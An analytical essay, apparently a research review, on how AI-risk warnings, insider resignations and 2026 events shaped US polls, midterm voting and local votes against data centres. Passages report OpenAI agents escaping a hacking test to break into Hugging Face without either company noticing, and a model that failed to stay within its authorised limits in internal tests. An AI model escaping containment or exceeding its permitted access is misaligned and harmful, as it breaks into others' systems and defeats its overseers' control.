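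Several small studies found that people become more worried when they read or hear about the dangers of AI. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each spend about three minutes reading one of four texts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little or no effect, but they also gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the audience of a talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

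| Study | What people read or heard | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | One short text about AI risk | 100 | 79% said they had become more concerned |
| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts from three articles about catastrophe | 97 | They saw AI's effect on society less favourably |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion lasting about an hour | 89 | The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |

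All three studies probably exaggerate the effect of the warnings. None compared people who received the warning with similar people who did not, and participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Wilson asked people how the text had changed their concern, which invites them to report a change. A fifth of his participants were friends and relatives. Soares, the speaker in one study, was also one of its authors.

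Wilson's four texts used different arguments. One cited expert opinion, including the dates from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and another told a story of humans gradually losing control. The story scored highest for both concern and support for regulation. But the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.179 for concern), so the result is at most a reason to run a larger experiment.

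Hou and colleagues had people read urgent articles about AI, including one that said the clock was ticking. There was very strong evidence that people thought worse of AI's effect on society afterwards. They also had less faith in safety testing, though the questions about testing were different before and after, which could explain some of the shift. The articles did not change what people thought about AI replacing workers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising since they had just read about catastrophic risks. A warning may leave readers with a worse general feeling about AI without convincing them of the particular claim the writer cares about.

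At Harvard, 61% of the audience did not change their estimate of the risk. The audience had come to hear a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was already about 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in response to a similar question in 2023. People who said they had known only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have been more likely to feel that they had known little before.

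The studies fit Menon and Zhang's pooled result, in which any forecast of job-replacing AI slightly raised concern. People who have heard few warnings seem quite willing to become more worried. None of the researchers checked whether the worry lasted a week, or whether anyone signed a petition, joined a group or wrote to anyone.

Evidence about videos is thinner still. View counts for the films and interviews about AI that reach millions of people show only that people started watching. The best-studied comparison is *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change. Jessica Nolan found that people who saw it knew more, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions, but that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action. Grant Jacobsen found that in the two months after the film's release, purchases of carbon offsets rose by about half in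 places near a cinema that showed it, relative to places further away. He found little sign that those buyers bought offsets again a year later.

A film can therefore get people to act, at least when the action is easy and only has to be done once. Carbon offsets were already on sale, so viewers could buy them the same evening. Someone who finishes a video about superintelligence has no similar purchase to make. If video makers want more than views, they could end with one specific request and count how many people follow it, which would also produce better evidence than anyone has now.

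### Should campaigners start with familiar harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs, children and relationships, and use the support they gain to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. A scandal about chatbots and teenagers, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and legal liability for harm, all of which could help with more dangerous systems later. The researchers compare this strategy to the environmental movement, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supplies grew into one political cause.

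This strategy had reached electoral politics by 2026. *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's Center for Humane Technology, advises candidates on how to talk about five issues, including job losses and harm to children.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development have tried the indirect approach and given it up. One expected that people who joined because of jobs or copyright would later come to share the concern about extinction, much as some people become vegan for the environment and later come to care about animals. Recruiting people this way was harder than he expected, and an appeal to a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI brought in nobody. He now thinks the movement should put extinction first in everything it does and use current events only as occasions to talk about it. Although this is one person's experience,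 it is evidence of what people did, unlike the ranking of 18 messages.

Critics of the indirect approach also think it will lead to the wrong laws. A government can require chatbots to check users' ages to protect teenagers, or tax companies that replace workers to protect jobs. Neither law would affect an AI company that uses its best model privately to build a better one, which is where METR found progress speeding up. Even compulsory testing before release would miss a dangerous system its developer hasn't released. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could end with age limits and parental controls that calm the public and change little else.

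The two groups may also want different things. Because so much investment now depends on AI development, a complete halt could cause a recession, and people who joined to protect their jobs might then leave. Supporters of a broad coalition reply that its members don't need to share reasons. One supporter's example is that astronomers and UFO enthusiasts can both want better telescopes. This works for a demand like independent audits, but probably not for a pause.

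Choosing a message by its survey results can also be dishonest. If a speaker warns about job losses because a survey found that message persuasive, but privately fears that everyone will die, her listeners will feel misled when they find out and will have good reason to distrust her next warning. A speaker who is worried about both can avoid this problem by mentioning both. Warnings about familiar harms can also turn out to be false alarms. Someone who predicts a wave of AI-assisted crime next year to get legislators' attention will be less persuasive the year after if it doesn't come.

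The indirect approach is weakest at conveying urgency. Benefits and retraining can repair much of the damage from unemployment afterwards, so it is reasonable to wait and see how bad it gets. Good and Bostrom argued for acting early because there may be no second chance to control a superintelligent machine. A listener who has heard only about jobs, however worried she is, has not heard that reason, so she may support a law without seeing any hurry to pass it.

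Message tests suggest that campaigners may not have to choose between talking about AI's present problems and warning of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The firm found that one sequence worked with all four groups. It begins with present problems such as jobs, harm to children, privacy and data centres, then describes how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and ends with the possibility of catastrophe.

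A few focus groups can't show how the country would respond, and approval on a dial is even weaker evidence that people will act than a stated preference. But the middle step wasn't available when Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages in October 2025. Campaigners then had no incident like this one to connect a chatbot on a phone with a system beyond human control, so a message about extinction might do better in the same test today. The sequence also gives listeners a sense that the problems are growing without naming a year that might pass uneventfully. The speaker doesn't have to hide anything, because she says what she fears most before she finishes.

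## Public opinion in 2026: accidents, insiders' warnings and the polls

In the second half of 2026, events provided much of the warning that campaigners had spent 2025 trying to put into words. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and people inside the AI industry resigned, gave warnings and asked for a slowdown. By the end of September, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that AI worried them. It is much less certain that they had become more worried, and when one pollster asked voters in November what had driven their choice, AI came last.

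### What the public heard

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also quotes his claim that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk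 and Sam Altman endorsed it. An employees' letter had a nearly identical title, "Pacing the Frontier", which stated its demand.

Bernie Sanders, a progressive senator, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, both called for federal action, while Trump himself continued to favour fast development. On 28 September, after most of that month's polling had finished, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

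These messages used time differently from *AI 2027*. The break-in had already happened, so people could be alarmed by it without believing a forecast. Amodei made a claim about the present, writing that AI systems were starting to improve their own successors, and he asked for a slower pace. Hubinger gave a 10% chance over ten years, which is about 1% a year if the risk is constant, though he may well expect it to rise.

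Even so, some coverage soon gave a date without Hubinger's 10% probability. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026) complained that the idea of AI ending humanity in a decade had monopolised public discussion, then called it a valid question whether AI would end humanity "by 2036".

### Five polls in one autumn

Pollsters asked American adults about AI in five national polls that autumn. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Some probably overstated how closely, but the message had clearly reached people who don't seek out news about AI.

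CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll by CBS and YouGov, and Landymore reports one by Politico. The other two polls are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

| Poll | Date and sample | On danger | On pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days ending 20 September, 1,277 adults | 73% worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm | 55% say slowing down would be good, 13% bad |
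| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Slow down, but very few would stop completely |
| Politico | September, over 2,000 adults | About two-thirds see at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | 48% favour an outright pause |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 30% would stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% would slow down |
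| AP-NORC | Autumn, before the midterm elections | About 8 in 10 call it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control | 64% say "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

The share of Americans who wanted to stop AI that month was near zero, 30% or 48%, depending on the poll. These results mostly reflect the answers each poll offered. Quinnipiac's respondents had four options, and nearly half picked slowing down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may choose a pause if the only alternative is to carry on, but choose a milder option if there is one. Support for a slower pace is a more robust finding than any of the figures for a halt, since it appeared under every wording.

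Respondents also wanted both speed and safety, which are hard to have together. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and only 23% chose staying ahead of other countries. The two results are compatible if people would like to win the race but care more about safety when they have to choose. When the president says that slowing down would hand the lead to China, he is telling them they do have to choose, and there is little sign in these polls that he had persuaded them to put speed first.

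Politico asked people how likely they thought it was that AI could wipe out humanity, which doesn't establish that most Americans are "terrified", the word used in Landymore's headline. A person can think destruction moderately likely without feeling much. The word "could" also makes the answers harder to interpret, since the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity may have meant that it probably will, or only that it is possible. Quinnipiac used even softer wording, asking whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

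Even after the break-in, the public worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Quinnipiac found a split of 52% to 33%, and CBS found the same order. This ranking is sensible if people judge by experience, because people have long used new tools to harm each other, while an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face once. It is still surprising a few weeks after the break-in was reported, if that news changed how people think about AI.

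### Whether opinion moved

A high number in September shows a rise only if pollsters asked the same question earlier. A few did.

| Question | Earlier answer | 2026 answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | Little different, March 2026 | 53%, September |
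| Workers worried that technology will soon make their jobs obsolete (Gallup) | 20%, 2025 | 27%, August |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37%, 2021 | 52% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew) | 64%, 2024 | 71% |

The Reuters/Ipsos question is the best test of how the September warnings affected opinion, because one poll came before them and the next came just after. The figure rose three points to its highest since the question was first asked in March. But if the August sample was about as large as September's, chance would produce a gap of three points or more about 12% of the time. Half of the respondents in September chose neither "negative" nor "positive", so opinion could have moved much further.

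Quinnipiac's comparison covers more events, since the break-in and the resignation both happened between March and September, and it shows almost no change. But the question is about daily life, so someone who had just read about Hugging Face could become much more afraid of a catastrophe and still expect their chatbot to do more good than harm this year.

None of the repeated questions is about catastrophe, the subject of the warnings. People have been tempted to fill the gap with older polls, such as the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, whose question differs too much from Quinnipiac's to show whether concern has risen or fallen. In the 2023 survey, 48% were concerned that AI was *likely* to cause human extinction. Three years later, 73% told Quinnipiac they were at least "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten human survival. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at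 5% could easily be somewhat concerned about that possibility and still deny that extinction is likely. Comparing the two figures gives an apparent rise of 25 points, but counting only Quinnipiac's "very concerned" respondents, 38%, gives a fall of 10.

Gallup found the clearest increase in worry. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of workers worried about becoming obsolete rose seven points in a year. The share was 13% when Gallup first asked in 2017. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* adds that worry about layoffs, shorter hours and lower wages was largely stable over the past year, so workers had not become more worried about their jobs in general.

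Gallup's interviews ran from 3 to 24 August. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came later, so they can't have caused the increase. The break-in came earlier, but a story about hacking gives workers little reason to think their own jobs are in danger. More likely causes are what they had seen at work and years of warnings about employment, including Amodei's 2025 warning about office jobs. Among college graduates, the worry had already risen from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, as ChatGPT and similar tools appeared.

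Workers' worry now varies more with age than with education. Of workers aged 18 to 44, 34% were worried, compared with 19% of older workers. The two groups gave similar answers in 2017 and 2018. Younger workers have longer careers ahead, so the same forecast covers more of their working lives. They are also more likely to hold or seek entry-level jobs, where dpa-AFX notes signs of weaker hiring, even though AI's overall effect on employment remained modest and unemployment was 4.1%.

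Responses to the Pew questions, which WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* summarises, moved in the same direction but more slowly. The rise in concern since 2021 covers the release of ChatGPT and everything after it, so it is very weak evidence about one summer. The expectation of fewer jobs was already widespread. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ daha çok işi yok edecek mi?* (2026) describes an Elon University survey from 20 to 24 August in which 83% of 1,158 adults thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created. The figure was 80% among people who had used a chatbot in the past week, so familiarity with the technology did little to reassure them.

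### Accidents and costly acts as evidence

An accident has advantages over a dated forecast as a warning. It cannot turn into a false alarm, and people don't have to understand exponential growth or trust anyone's probabilities to grasp it. The Hugging Face break-in also contradicted the common, comforting belief that a company would notice if its AI did something dangerous. But an accident that causes limited damage can reassure people too. Someone who hears that agents escaped and life went on may conclude that companies can handle such things.

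Resignations are a different kind of evidence, because the speaker gives something up. Coxon gave up his job, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity in Anthropic had vested. We can be fairly confident that he believed what he said, but he could still have been wrong. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people, and in any group that large a few will hold extreme views and act on them, whatever the real danger is. Hubinger's estimate is useful further evidence because it shows that at least one scientist still employed by Anthropic also took the possibility seriously.

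Amodei gave up less by publishing his essay. He asked rivals to slow down along with Anthropic, so his company need not fall behind if they agree. But a chief executive who wants to raise money would not normally ask for slower progress. Altman's and Musk's endorsements are weaker evidence still, because a public endorsement requires almost no sacrifice until somebody has to cancel a training run.

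The public seems to have found the warnings believable despite distrusting the people who gave them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Yet in the Politico poll, only 26% thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. These results are consistent, because if a manufacturer admits that his product might be lethal, the admission is even more alarming when nobody trusts him, since he is also in charge of the product.

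It might even explain why people wanted rules more than reassurance. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. As with the bans and pauses that people supported in earlier surveys, respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

Accidents and costly acts got attention and gave the public a reason for concern that, unlike a predicted date, did not depend on a forecaster's record. Answers to repeated poll questions suggest that these events changed opinion only slightly, or that they changed beliefs about catastrophe that no earlier poll had measured in the same words. The polls also can't separate the effects of the break-in, the resignation and the essay, because all three happened within about ten weeks. If Quinnipiac asks its question about human survival again in 2027, the answers will at least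 show whether the concern has lasted after news coverage has faded.

### AI at the midterms

The congressional elections on 3 November were a rough test of how highly Americans ranked AI against other issues. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey from the spring, only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

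AI was not among the top three issues for registered voters in Gallup's October 2026 poll. Gallup interviewed 1,057 of them between 1 and 19 October about 11 issues. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important to their vote, 50% said the same of healthcare and 47% of the war with Iran. Climate change came last, at 29%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the same top three. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in a Pew survey called the economy very important.

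AP-NORC asked directly about AI, and the economy and living costs came well ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Ekonomist's *Seçimlerin kaderini ekonomi, İran savaşı ve sağlık hizmetleri belirleyecek* gives AP-NORC's figures for the leading issues: 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for Iran.

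It would be odd if AI had ranked above these issues. The war had started in February, and by the end of October the average price of petrol had risen from about $2.98 to $4.18 a gallon. A voter who ranks that above AI may be just as worried about AI as a campaigner would like, but she also has a bill to pay this week. An issue's rank depends on how pressing the other issues are as well as on how much people worry about it, and in 2026 the other issues were more pressing than usual.

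After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' exit poll found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

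Both can be true, because a question that makes people pick one thing leaves out everything they rank below it. If all voters cared most about prices and second most about a data centre planned near their homes, they could all call data centres a major factor, yet none would name them as what drove their vote. This fits the exit poll, since CBS News adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

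The 1% also understates how much voters cared, because people can vote on an issue only if the candidates differ on it. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and about 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, which Americans have resented for decades.

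Evidence from outside the United States is much more limited. In the 2026 survey of 15 countries, a third of people ranked AI among their top concerns. That is far more than 1%, but AI could make that list much more easily, since respondents could name other concerns as well and were not casting a vote. The result does suggest that American worry about AI is not just a product of American politics. One survey can't show whether the break-in or the September warnings changed anyone's mind abroad, and most of the people giving those warnings were speaking to Americans about American companies.

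### The vote against data centres

AI did badly as a national issue but very well as a local one. On 3 November, opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) lists among the measures a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban on construction in Ohio. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres also helped shape key races between candidates as the Democrats won control of Congress, and that well-funded groups backing faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

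Voters' own explanations don't support reading these results as the urgency that AI forecasters had failed to produce. In August, the survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo had asked 1,000 adults about data centres, and 65% opposed having them built in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of water and electricity. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Most people gave reasons that would also apply to a noisy factory that used a lot of water.

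Opposition to data centres does have some connection with views of AI, though. In CBS's exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were against a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Some people may have judged the data centre by their existing view of AI, while others may have come to dislike AI because of the noise. A single exit poll can't show which was more common.

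The link to the Democrats' success is also uncertain. Among opponents of data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, so some of this gap would exist even if the issue affected nobody's vote. The researchers found that the association remained after accounting for party, ideology and demographics, which is better evidence. But they measured voting intentions in August, and they claim only that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed.

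Worry about jobs is another possible explanation for the public's mood. CBS's September poll found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it, while age and party made little difference. Some of the alarm about human survival may therefore have started as alarm about work. Some worry about work may in turn reflect ordinary party politics. The share of Americans who called unemployment a very big national problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026). It rose by 18 points among Democrats but only 4 among Republicans, whose party held the White House, so fear of AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase.

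Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard less specific complaints. According to Mills, he said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, connected this with long-standing distrust of technology companies. Executives' warnings about jobs and other risks had also reinforced people's fears about AI. If they are right, the public had absorbed the message that AI was advancing quickly, but not the predicted dates, and connected it with their existing worries.

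The local measures had nearly everything that warnings about AI timelines lack. The harm was close to home and easy to picture. There was a deadline, because a data centre is much harder to stop once it is built. Above all, each voter could do something that took a few minutes and could settle the matter. By contrast, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. He was worried about his own job and had thought about robots killing everyone, and he concluded, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

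His case and the ballot measures both fit the explanation that people rank AI low partly because they feel helpless. Neither proves it, since water and electricity bills might have brought people out to vote whatever they thought about AI. The measures are also poorly suited to reducing the danger that Coxon and Hubinger described. A company that cannot build in one county can look in the next, or abroad, so the measures would slow development of the most powerful models only if enough places refused. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that built their data centres overseas.
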